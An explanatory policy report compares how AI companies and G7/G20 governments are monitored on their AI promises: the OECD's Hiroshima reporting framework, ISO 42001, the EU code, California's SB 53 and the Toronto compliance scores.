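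ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in December 2023, requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 safeguards, called controls, and a company must justify leaving any of them out. An outside auditor can refuse to certify the company and normally returns every year. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025.

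The standard is precise about management but does not limit what a model may be able to do. A company could keep its certificate after releasing a dangerous model if it had followed its own procedures. Evidence is also lacking that certified companies have fewer accidents. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, which is slow for AI, although a company must update its own risk assessments more often.

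The Hiroshima code is less detailed than the Forum's reports and harder to audit than the ISO standard. But eight G7 members have agreed to it, and anyone can read it for free, whereas ISO charges for its text.

### Do the forums only endorse what companies already do?

There is good evidence that G7 governments based the Hiroshima code on the existing promises of leading companies. In July 2023 seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, invite outsiders to report flaws, mark AI-generated content, publish their systems' limits, study risks to society and work on the world's greatest challenges. Each commitment appeared in the code three months later, sometimes in nearly the same words. The code's main additions are actions on risk policies, technical standards and data.

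Leading companies also helped design the reporting framework. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 organisations on the task force that informed the framework, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. These companies know the subject best, but a company is unlikely to propose a practice it would find expensive to adopt.

Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, gave the best reply to this objection when the code came out. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, it supported the code because the code would make the White House commitments apply "not just in the US but globally". A developer in Seoul or Tel Aviv has no particular reason to act on a promise by seven American companies, but might act on a code that its own government supports or that a large customer mentions in a contract.

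The first organisations to publish reports on how they apply the code included some from outside the original group, such as the Israeli developer AI21 and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by CAIDP, an American non-profit that trains AI policy professionals. Rendtorff-Smith and her colleagues count 25 reports published in 2025 and 31 submitted under the revised questionnaire between June and September 2026. Japan has had less success at home, where seven companies were reporting in both April 2025 and October 2026.

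CAIDP welcomed the reports but doubts that voluntary commitments are enough, and in 2025 it urged G7 leaders to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. Endorsement seems to work best when people have another reason to act, such as a regulation or a customer's demand. The bill of materials may have both incentives, but most of the 11 actions have neither outside the EU and the few American states that regulate frontier developers.

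The reports are still weak evidence that the code has changed what anyone does. In *Reporting Framework*, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says participants described several internal benefits from the exercise, and Brookings expects companies to improve by seeing how others manage risk. A convincing case would be a company that did no outside testing in 2023, does it now, and can show that the code was the reason. Such cases are hard to find, partly because a company that adopted a practice last month can give the same answer as one that has had it for years.

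## Monitoring what AI companies do

Suppose an AI developer promises to have outsiders test every major model before release. Publishing a page about its outside testing would be disclosure. To monitor the promise, someone would have to ask after each release who tested the model and when, and record the answers and any failure to answer. To verify it, they would need the testers' own dated results, because the developer's account could be mistaken or dishonest.

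G7 governments asked the OECD for a way to monitor the Hiroshima code of conduct. The OECD responded with the Hiroshima reporting framework, under which companies fill in a questionnaire by an annual deadline and the OECD publishes their answers. This is monitoring only in a weak sense, because it relies on disclosure by companies and nobody verifies what they report.

### From the G7's request to the first reports

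In their Trento declaration of March 2024, quoted by CAIDP, G7 ministers promised "appropriate tools and mechanisms for monitoring the application of the Code of Conduct". This monitoring would cover only organisations that had chosen to commit to the code. Companies could therefore decline to follow the code or to report on it. G7 leaders backed the plan at their Apulia summit that June.

The OECD tested a draft questionnaire between 9 July and 6 September 2024. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries took part, including AI developers, start-ups, universities and firms that sell AI audits. None came from France or Italy, although Italy held the G7 presidency. After the pilot, the G7 planned to shorten the questionnaire, compare it with other reporting schemes to avoid duplication,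 and build an online form.

The framework opened on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris AI summit, with a first deadline of 15 April. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* names ten companies that had pledged to take part in the first round. Nine of them had reports on the OECD's site by late April, and Amazon's appeared on 31 October.

### What the OECD asks and what it checks

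The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven sections, which covered risk evaluation, security, public documentation, internal governance, marking AI content, safety research and the use of AI for social benefit. Only one question had a plain yes-or-no box, and companies could answer the others at any length. They had to explain, for example, how they define unreasonable risks, how they test whether a model is fit to leave development, and whether they have a programme to detect insider threats.

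An organisation can report if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba cannot report from China.

The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". They can ask for supporting information in private but do not have to.

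Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire appear on an OECD webpage under the "HAIP Brand" (for Hiroshima AI Process). The OECD says the brand is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. The OECD may remove an organisation if it learns that the organisation gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. OECD staff do not check for either, so a journalist, a regulator or an employee would probably have to expose the problem.

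### Who reports and who does not

Official pages give different totals for the reports. The publication dates on the OECD list show that nearly all of the differences arise because the reports were counted on different dates.

| Date | Total reports | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 19 | First round |
| 28 May 2025 | 20 | TELUS Digital |
| 18 November 2025 | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA |
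| 29 December 2025 | 25 | Infosys |
| 2 October 2026 | 56 | 31 reports on the revised questionnaire |
| 30 November 2026 | 60 | Four more |

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page mistakenly says that its 2025 study analysed 25 reports. The study's abstract says 20, and the other five reports appeared only after the study came out in September 2025.

The 60 reports come from 44 organisations, because 16 of the 25 that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026. The OECD requires a new report at least every 12 months, and by the end of November the other nine were overdue, including Amazon, SoftBank and AI21. The companies that did report again were also slow. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first reports in April 2025 and their second 18 months later, in October 2026. Some of the October reports were for the second quarter, so they were at least three months old when they became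 public.

Participation follows the G7 presidency to some extent. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France chaired the G7. They include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and several small AI firms. No organisation from Britain or Italy reported in either year (Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google reports from the United States).

Meta, xAI and Mistral are the most important eligible developers that have never reported. Meta and Mistral sat on the task force that helped the OECD design the framework. In May, OECD (2026) named Mistral among 55 organisations that had pledged to use the new version. Only about 20 of the 55 had used it by the end of November. Amazon had pledged again and was late again. Anthropic reported although it was not on the list.

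Companies that don't file Hiroshima reports seem to have weaker safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave failing grades to three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which has filed a report. Anthropic, which has filed two, got the highest grade. But Meta came fourth without ever reporting, and DeepSeek isn't eligible to report, so a company's absence from the OECD's list is only weak evidence about its safety practices.

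### What the OECD learned from 20 reports

In September 2025 the OECD published Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, its study of the first 20 reports. The study compares organisations' answers about themselves under the questionnaire's seven themes, but does not test whether those answers are true.

The study found that organisations assessed risk by combining measurements with expert judgement, and often borrowed their risk categories from the EU AI Act or the OECD's principles. Large companies tended to consider harm to society as a whole, while small ones concentrated on their own sector. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the study, adds that a few organisations were looking into security problems that artificial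 general intelligence might bring.

Many organisations reported red-teaming their systems, and a growing number used AI tools to test other AI. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, the OECD's earlier summary of the first 19 reports, found that secure test environments were standard. Some organisations also paid outside auditors or consulted expert panels.

Incident reporting was less developed. Organisations had response plans, and several published updates or exchanged information about threats with other companies, but such practices can still leave large gaps. In November 2025, seven months after Google filed its Hiroshima report, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* found no public information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. Google had promised only to "aim" to tell governments if a model posed a serious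 unmitigated risk to the public.

Most organisations told users when they were dealing with an AI system, usually through a notice or a policy. Few also provided technical evidence of where a piece of content came from, known as provenance. Some of the larger firms were trying out watermarks and cryptographic signatures.

Words such as "most" and "many" are hard to interpret here because the 20 organisations included a preparatory school, several telecommunications companies and a consultancy. Readers can learn little from their practices about how OpenAI tests a model for help with biological weapons. A finding about the four or five frontier developers would have been more useful for safety than one about all 20. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that the reports varied widely and partly blamed the unstructured form.

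A larger review, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), was more critical. It drew on 24 reports of 9 to 60 pages, a survey of 110 people who work on AI, and interviews with some of those involved. Thirteen reports covered the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Few separated what a company already did from what it planned to do. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave an error rate or a test score, so readers could not tell whether the red-teaming worked.

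### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It wanted more small and medium-sized firms to take part. Each organisation now states whether it develops models, builds applications or deploys other people's systems, and the form marks the questions relevant to that role. Respondents can tick boxes for many answers and refer to tools in an OECD catalogue.

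Tick-box answers are easier to compare than written descriptions, but they can leave out a lot. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a company picks from 17 ways of finding risks, including "independent third-party red teaming". A developer can tick this box whether it gave 100 specialists three months with an unreleased model or hired a consultant for an afternoon. In the first version, the OECD asked companies to describe how they tested, but many answered vaguely.

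The new form requires more information in other places. Every respondent must explain in writing how it decides that a severe risk has become unreasonable. It must also state who has the authority to deploy a model, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place. Developers of AI agents say whether they restrict the tools an agent can use, log its actions and let a human interrupt it. Companies also state whether a government AI safety or security institute took part in their testing.

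The easier questions have therefore not necessarily reduced the detail available about frontier developers. A company that answers the written questions seriously will reveal more about its release decisions than the first version required, while one that writes two sentences and ticks the boxes will reveal less about its tests. Neither company has to give results, because the sections on risk, security and transparency cover which measures a company uses but not what it found by using them.

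The larger effect of version 2.0 may be on who reports. Five of the 35 reports published in October and November come from companies that train their own large general-purpose models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of the newcomers build on or use other companies' models. Their reports may help their customers, but the rising total is not a reason to worry less about frontier models.

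Companies helped with the revision, as they had with the first version. According to IT Brief Australia, Microsoft says it was part of the informal task force that developed version 2.0.

### What an outsider can learn from one answer

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is one of the fuller reports from a frontier developer. OpenAI wrote that more than 100 external red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had tested its GPT-4o model before release. It said it had also worked with the American and British government institutes and with two independent testing groups, METR and Apollo. It listed its risk metrics as the frequency of flagged outputs, quality scores and performance differences between demographic groups, along with expert judgement. It warned that some risks are hard to measure and that scores can go out of date as a model changes.

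Outsiders can confirm some of this. METR and Apollo have each published accounts of testing OpenAI's o1 models, and the two government institutes published a joint report on o1 in December 2024. OpenAI's programme for paying people who find security flaws is also public.

Readers have to trust OpenAI for the rest. OpenAI gave the same number of red-teamers in its system card for GPT-4o, the document it published about the model's safety, but that doesn't independently confirm the figure. Readers cannot tell what the testers found that OpenAI left out, or whether any result delayed a release. OpenAI also wrote that a model with a "High" capability score needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before deployment, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

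OpenAI's answer also covers the company as a whole rather than each model. Its main example, GPT-4o, was 11 months old when the report appeared on 15 April 2025. The day before, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and the report does not mention this.

A later case at Anthropic shows that outsiders who know only that a company uses a safeguard cannot tell where it is missing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. The public learned of this because Anthropic disclosed it in its own risk report in August 2026.

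Comparing OpenAI with a rival is even harder. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question about testing by referring readers to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. Most of its other answers also refer readers to the Hub. This satisfies the OECD's checks because Anthropic has filled in every box and the pages exist.

But Anthropic can edit those pages at any time. The hub's *Voluntary Commitments* page now describes a framework for complying with SB 53, a Californian law that the governor signed five months after Anthropic filed its report. The OECD's archive preserves what OpenAI said in April 2025, but Anthropic's report mostly refers readers to its website, where they will now find text that Anthropic wrote later.

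Test scores alone would not solve the problem, because they depend so much on how the test is done. A model that refuses 99 percent of blunt requests for bomb-making instructions could easily be less safe than a rival that refuses 90 percent of requests disguised as fiction or chemistry homework. For their scores to be comparable, the companies would have to run the same test, which the OECD doesn't ask them to do.

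### Seoul, Brussels, California and New York

Four other schemes ask frontier developers for similar information. They differ most in what happens to a company that gives a false answer.

| Scheme | Who reports | What others check | After a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Any eligible organisation that wants to | Eligibility, completeness and links | The OECD may remove the company from a webpage |
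| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Companies that signed, 20 in all | Nothing routinely; no body has the job | Bad publicity |
| EU code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models that sign; the safety chapter covers only the most capable models | The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
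| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for those above $500 million in annual revenue | No routine inspection, but the law protects whistleblowers and the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers above $500 million in annual revenue | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

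Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments at the May 2024 AI summit, and four joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This promise is stronger than anything in the Hiroshima code, which has no thresholds. The signatories include Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. But only twelve companies have published a framework, and no organisation is responsible for asking the others why they haven't.

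The EU code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risk, signatories give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and they generally need independent outside evaluators. They must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how detailed such a framework can be, with separate parts on the resources for evaluations, the methods for monitoring models after release and the events that call for an updated model report.

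Mistral signed the code and xAI signed its safety chapter, so two companies missing from the OECD's list have agreed to report to the EU's AI Office. Meta refused to sign. Officials at the AI Office can check the companies' answers, which readers of the Hiroshima reports can't do. But the public will see less of the EU reports, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to reduce the risks.

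California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's deadline will be 72 hours. California also requires summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models that a developer is using internally. A yearly questionnaire is badly suited to monitoring those risks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before announcing them. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, which has advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it.

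SB 53 may also have accidentally given the Hiroshima reports some legal force. The law forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, even in documents that California does not require. A developer that lied in a Hiroshima report about testing its models for biological weapons risks could apparently be penalised in California. Honest mistakes made on reasonable grounds are exempt. No court has yet ruled on whether the law covers Hiroshima reports.

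### The case for voluntary reporting

The Hiroshima framework reaches further than any of these laws, with reports from 11 countries and from companies of every size. Firms that will never train a frontier model can use its questions to examine how they handle AI, and several participants said that reporting had clarified who was responsible for what. For safety at the frontier, though, three more reports, from Meta, xAI and Mistral, would be more useful than 30 from firms that use other companies' models.

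Defenders also expect companies to be more candid when nobody will punish them. Participants in the first round strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, because it could penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. Anthropic's account of its missing filters was candid, and it might have been more cautious if the company had expected a fine for every admission. But that account appeared in Anthropic's own risk report. The lack of penalties does not seem to have made companies more candid in the first-round Hiroshima reports, where Bogen and colleagues found that those under the most public scrutiny tended to give less detail, even though they had the most staff to provide it.

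The case for a common format is stronger. Companies already publish safety frameworks, system cards and blog posts, but the OECD's *Building trust in AI* argues that these are hard to compare because they are all organised differently. The paper draws on Anthropic's experience, though the way Anthropic filled in the form makes it an awkward example. Version 2.0 should help, because companies that tick boxes are at least answering the same questions.

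In its June 2026 policy proposals, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "transparency alone is not sufficient for advanced AI". It proposed that developers publish a system card with every major release and a risk report at least every six months, twice as often as the OECD requires.

The Hiroshima framework fails to expose companies that break their word. A developer could stop its outside testing tomorrow, leave last year's report on the OECD's site for another 11 months and then tick the same box again. The OECD could make this harder without new legal powers. It could save a dated copy of every page a report relies on and ask companies to name the outside tester for each major model. It could also check answers to the new question about government institutes. Its member governments run most of those institutes, so staff could often confirm a "yes" by email.

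## Monitoring what governments do

The OECD collects AI companies' answers about the Hiroshima code, but neither the G7 nor the G20 has asked anyone to do the same for governments' own promises on AI. The closest substitute is the work of the University of Toronto's G7 and G20 Research Groups. Every year their volunteers pick some of the promises leaders made at the last summit and score how far each member acted on them.

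Compliance scorers have rated the G7 since 1996 and the G20 since 2008, and most claims about how well governments keep their AI promises rely on these scores. Whether "91 percent compliance" is an excellent record depends on what the scorers required governments to do, and on AI they have sometimes required very little.

### From a sentence to a percentage

The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) explains the method. Scorers first go through the summit texts and count the commitments. A commitment has to be precise, about the future and politically binding on the members themselves. A lot depends on the verb. "We will" and "we pledge" count as commitments, "we welcome" and "we note" do not, and "we support" depends on the context.

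Leaders make too many commitments for volunteers to check them all. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assessed 20 of the summit's 148. The scorers aim for a balanced set that reflects the summit's priorities, but they may also consider whether members could comply within a year and whether reliable information exists. These criteria are sensible for people with limited time, but they make scorers less likely to choose a slow or secret promise, such as one to share intelligence about dangerous models.

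The scorers then write a rubric for each chosen commitment, which defines its terms and states what a member must do to earn each score:

- +1 for full or nearly full compliance
- 0 for partial compliance or work in progress
- −1 for doing nothing, or for acting against the commitment

Analysts look for evidence from the day after the summit until shortly before the next one. The manual gives priority to government press releases and other official sources, followed by international organisations and major news outlets. This monitoring does not amount to verification, because the government being assessed publishes much of the evidence. If analysts find no evidence for a member, it gets a score of −1.

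Finally, the scorers average the members' scores and convert the result:

percentage = (average + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

At the 2021 Rome summit, for example, G20 leaders promised to advance implementation of their AI Principles while considering the needs of small firms and start-ups. In the *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report*, Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov (2022) gave compliance scores of +1 to ten of the 20 members, 0 to nine and −1 to one.

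1. The scores add up to 10 + 0 − 1 = 9.
2. The average is 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45.
3. The percentage is (0.45 + 1) ÷ 2 × 100 = 72.5, which they round to 73.

Converting the scores to percentages makes compliance look rather better than it is, because the group would still score 50 percent if every government did only part of what it had promised. The G20's average on all subjects is 71 percent across 447 assessments (Kirton 2026, *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance*). This is +0.42 on the original scale, closer to partial than to full compliance.

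Small differences in score also mean little, because one member moving up one step raises the score by 2.5 points for a G20 commitment with 20 members and by 6.25 points for a G7 commitment with eight.

### Rome and New Delhi

At the New Delhi summit in September 2023, G20 leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave every member the top score for compliance with this promise.

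| Score | Rome commitment (actions from November 2021 to October 2022) | New Delhi commitment (actions from September 2023 to October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Argentina, Brazil, China, France, India, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States, EU | All 20 members |
| 0 | Australia, Canada, Germany, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Türkiye | None |
| −1 | South Africa | None |
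| Average | +0.45 (73%) | +1.00 (100%) |

The two summits' scores don't show that governments improved, because the rubrics were so different. For full marks on the Rome commitment, a member needed strong action in five areas: research, digital infrastructure and data, the policy environment, workforce skills, and international cooperation. Some of that action had to be for small firms or start-ups. Strong action meant something like spending money, changing a law or building an institution, and declarations and discussions did not count. Russia got 0 because it had taken strong action in only one area. South Africa got −1 because the analyst had searched five South African websites and found nothing.

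(Alexander Ignatov, of a state academy in Moscow, directed the Rome AI assessment and scored Russia himself. There is no sign that he was generous to it.)

The analysts were less strict about what counted as AI. Britain's entry for the Rome commitment includes AI research fellowships and a project on technical standards for AI, but it also includes broadband for public buildings, an app to protect people from online espionage, and a Rolls-Royce power station for use in space.

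The five areas came from the policy recommendations that accompany the G20's AI Principles. The principles themselves include one on robustness, security and safety, but the rubric did not test it separately. A government could therefore score 100 percent for implementing the AI Principles without doing anything specifically to make AI safer.

### How Russia earned full marks

The New Delhi rubric asked only whether a member had promoted international cooperation and discussions on governance. The action did not have to be new. Russia's entry includes the following:

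- It joined the consensus on two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI, in March and July 2024.
- Its officials met Chinese officials in Beijing to discuss military uses of AI, and the two countries' presidents later agreed to hold regular consultations on AI.
- It signed a memorandum with Iran on research into AI ethics.
- Its foreign minister discussed global governance, including AI, with Brazil's president.

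The analyst counted the UN resolutions as strong action on cooperation, and the bilateral talks and the memorandum as strong action on governance. This is defensible because the leaders had promised to hold talks, and Russia did so, mostly with friendly governments. But someone worried about AI risks would learn very little from Russia's perfect score.

The UN resolutions are particularly weak evidence because the General Assembly adopted both by consensus, so nearly any of the UN's 193 members could claim the same credit. Analysts listed them as evidence for Argentina, Australia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and South Africa as well as Russia.

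Mexico's score is hard to justify even under this lenient rubric. Its entry praises the country's strong action on AI governance, then concludes in the next sentence that Mexico "did not take strong action towards furthering discussions on international AI governance". If the second sentence is correct, Mexico should probably have received 0, which would have lowered the G20's score to 97.5 percent. The report also credits Argentina and Mexico with signing the Council of Europe's AI convention, but the event it cites took place in May 2024, four months before the convention opened for signature.

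### The G7's 74, 83 and 91 percent

The G7 figures in circulation differ mainly because they cover different commitments and dates.

| Compliance | Commitments scored | Actions counted |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 22 on all digital subjects | Since 2000 |
| 83% | Six on digital subjects from Kananaskis | Up to 28 December 2025 |
| 91% | The same six | Up to 1 June 2026 |

Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2026) gives the scores behind the 83 percent, and their final report gives those behind the 91 percent. In the five months between the two cut-off dates, the scorers raised seven individual scores from 0 to +1. Germany, Italy, Britain and the EU each gained one on protecting data against quantum computers, which has little to do with AI. The other three were for France and Germany on AI for small firms, and for France on AI for energy systems.

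Only two of the six commitments are about AI. One was to keep investing in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI, and the other was to adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains. Each scored 88 percent. Japan complied only partly with both, as did the United States with the one on small firms and Britain with the one on energy. Both promote the use of AI, so the 91 percent figure, which Kirton cited at Evian as proof of the G7's performance, contains no evidence about whether governments reduced AI's risks.

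Kirton attaches the 74 percent figure to the AI and quantum commitments of 2018 and 2025, but Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, explains that it covers digital subjects in general. The figure is also inconsistent with Scott's yearly averages, which are 100 percent for 2000, 97 for 2023, 94 for 2024 and a low of 72 for 2019. Even if the scorers assessed just one commitment from each of the three best years, and the other 19 all scored 72 percent, the average would be above 75. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, or the scorers must have calculated them in different ways.

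Among members, Britain scores highest on digital commitments with 90 percent, followed by the EU with 88 and Canada with 86. The United States, France and Germany each score 76 percent, Japan 71 and Italy 51. The 39-point gap between Britain and Italy is probably too large to be an accident of scoring, though it could partly reflect how much each government publishes about its work.

### Are high scores just a sign of easy promises?

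New Delhi suggests that they can be, and so does the lowest score from Kananaskis, 31 percent, which went to a promise to write a roadmap for trade in critical minerals. Anyone can check whether a roadmap exists and contains the promised criteria, so that promise is much easier to fail than a promise to promote cooperation.

Kirton tested this idea in a part he added to the manual in March 2026, and reached the opposite conclusion. He called a commitment ambitious if its verb promised more than members were already doing. The 12 ambitious commitments among the 20 from Kananaskis seemed to do far better than the other eight. He reported average interim compliance of 78 percent for the ambitious ones and 35 percent for the rest.

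However, the 35 percent comes from Kirton's own formula, which halved the scores of unambitious commitments as a penalty. He then reported the halved average as their compliance. The original average must have been about 71 percent, since all 20 commitments averaged 75. The real gap is therefore about seven points.

The verbs are also a doubtful measure of ambition. "Promote" is on Kirton's list of ambitious verbs, so the New Delhi promise to promote cooperation would probably count as ambitious. A promise to "continue" inspecting every frontier model before release would be much harder to keep, but it would not count as ambitious.

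The small sample is a separate weakness. Scott counts 332 G7 commitments on digital subjects, and the scorers have assessed 22 of them, or about 7 percent. At Kananaskis they assessed two of roughly 47 on AI. The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur 2025) assessed 13 commitments, none of them on AI. The closest was a promise to work with online platforms on transparency, which scored 79 percent. Under the rubric for that promise, a member could get partial credit for attending meetings even if what it said there was unknown.

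### Would governments have acted anyway?

The manual does not require proof that a summit promise caused a government's action, so a government that fulfils a commitment by chance can still count as compliant. For example, analysts credited several members for attending the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, which Britain had announced in June, three months before the leaders met in New Delhi. Türkiye's entry for the Rome commitment opens with a national AI strategy that the country had launched two months before the Rome summit.

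Applying the same rubric to countries outside the forum would be an inexpensive way to investigate. If Singapore and Kenya did as well as the G20's members on the New Delhi commitment, it would be hard to argue that the G20 had made much difference. The published AI assessments do not include this comparison.

Even an action that the summit caused may not reduce any risk. Suppose leaders promise to strengthen AI testing, and a government responds by opening an institute with ten staff and no access to unreleased models. The government would have a good claim to a score of +1, but a dangerous model would be no more likely to be caught. To estimate impact from compliance, the manual suggests multiplying each member's score by the size of its economy. That indicates how much a member's actions could matter, but not whether they worked.

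### The scorers' replies

The scorers concede most of this in their manual. They warn readers not to assume that a government complied entirely because of a summit commitment, unless someone has traced the decision in detail. They acknowledge that analysts judge governments against what those governments promised, which may be less than the problem requires. They also say that some promises take longer than a year to fulfil, that breaking a promise may be wise if circumstances change, and that leaders may reach their most important agreements in private.

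The groups also have a good reply to the charge that they are too lenient. Missing information tends to lower a score, as it did for South Africa. Scores can also fall as events unfold, as the United States' did on peace in the Middle East, from +1 in the interim Kananaskis report to −1 in the final one. The groups publish their rubrics and sources, in more detail than most governments give about their own promises, so critics can find the contradiction in Mexico's entry and recalculate the result.

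Another reply is that governments do not keep their domestic promises much better. The manual cites a project at Laval University in Quebec that found four Canadian governments elected between 2004 and 2011 fulfilled an average of 33 percent of their campaign pledges after one year and 72 percent by the end of their terms. The comparison has limited use because politicians design campaign pledges to take several years, and the Toronto scale gives 50 percent for partial compliance.

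The weakness is therefore mostly in the promises. Better scorers could have corrected Mexico's entry, but scoring a promise to hold discussions would still provide no evidence about safety.

### What goes with higher scores

The Research Groups have looked for what makes governments more likely to comply. Naming an established international organisation seems to help. In the G20, Kirton matched six subjects with such an organisation, for example finance with the Financial Stability Board, and found average compliance of 74 percent, against 71 percent for all subjects. The difference is small, little more than the 2.5 points by which the group's average rises when one of 20 members moves up one step. On climate, ministerial meetings and short deadlines also go with higher scores. On gender equality, one of the helpful features is a mechanism for members to monitor themselves.

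The direction of causation is also unclear. Leaders may set deadlines when they already expect to meet them. Kirton finds that subjects with more commitments often have higher compliance, and macroeconomic policy has the most of both, with 530 commitments and 81 percent compliance. But finance ministries manage the economy every day regardless of summits, and development has 415 commitments but only 68 percent compliance. AI is among the features associated with higher compliance on digital subjects. That might mean that leaders take AI seriously, or just that they promised things their governments were already doing.

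### Governments reporting on themselves

Governments sometimes monitor their own summit promises. The G7 (then the G8) set up an accountability working group in 2009, which reports mainly on development aid. Aid promises come with amounts and dates, so a shortfall is hard to hide. In 2011 the leaders admitted that "all commitments have not been met in full", in a passage the manual quotes.

There is no comparable admission about AI. In 2020 the G20 published examples of national policies for advancing its AI Principles, and in 2021 it published a collection on helping small firms adopt AI. These collections are useful to officials looking for ideas, but a government that has done nothing can leave itself out. At Evian, G7 leaders asked for an assessment of progress on children's online safety, which is closer to monitoring, but they did not ask for one on frontier models.

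South Africa's G20@20 review, published on 5 December 2025, covered 2008 to 2024. In Kirton's summary, the review attributes a decline in effectiveness to geopolitics, a broadening agenda and too little continuity between presidencies. It recommends concentrating on economic subjects, including the digital economy, and working closely with organisations such as the OECD and the Financial Stability Board. It also calls for periodic reviews of the agenda and working methods.

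This review assessed the institution rather than whether individual members had kept their promises. Kirton wants the next review, due within three to five years, to use compliance data and include the leaders' views. That may be difficult because members are divided over whether to have stronger monitoring at all.

By Kirton's count, G20 leaders made 79 commitments on accountability between 2008 and 2016, but only one from 2017 to 2024. They first took up AI in 2018, when they had almost stopped making commitments to monitor themselves.

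### Money laundering, finance and trade

G7 and G20 leaders have set up much tougher monitoring on other subjects. The best example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created at its Paris summit in 1989 to fight money laundering. The FATF is not based on a treaty either, and its recommendations are not legally binding. But it has a permanent secretariat, housed at the OECD, and within a year it had written 40 recommendations specific enough to check. One of them, in its current form, covers whether authorities can find out who really owns a company.

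FATF members examine one another through mutual evaluations. A team of officials from other countries, with help from the secretariat, studies a country's laws and then visits for about two weeks to question regulators, police, prosecutors and banks. The team rates the country on each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. It also rates how well the country achieves 11 results, such as confiscating criminals' money. The members discuss the draft report before the FATF publishes it.

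The FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their problems under closer monitoring. For those on the "black list", which has long included Iran and North Korea, the FATF asks other governments to take special precautions or countermeasures. G20 members can be listed too. Türkiye was on the grey list from 2021 to 2024, and South Africa from 2023 to 2025.

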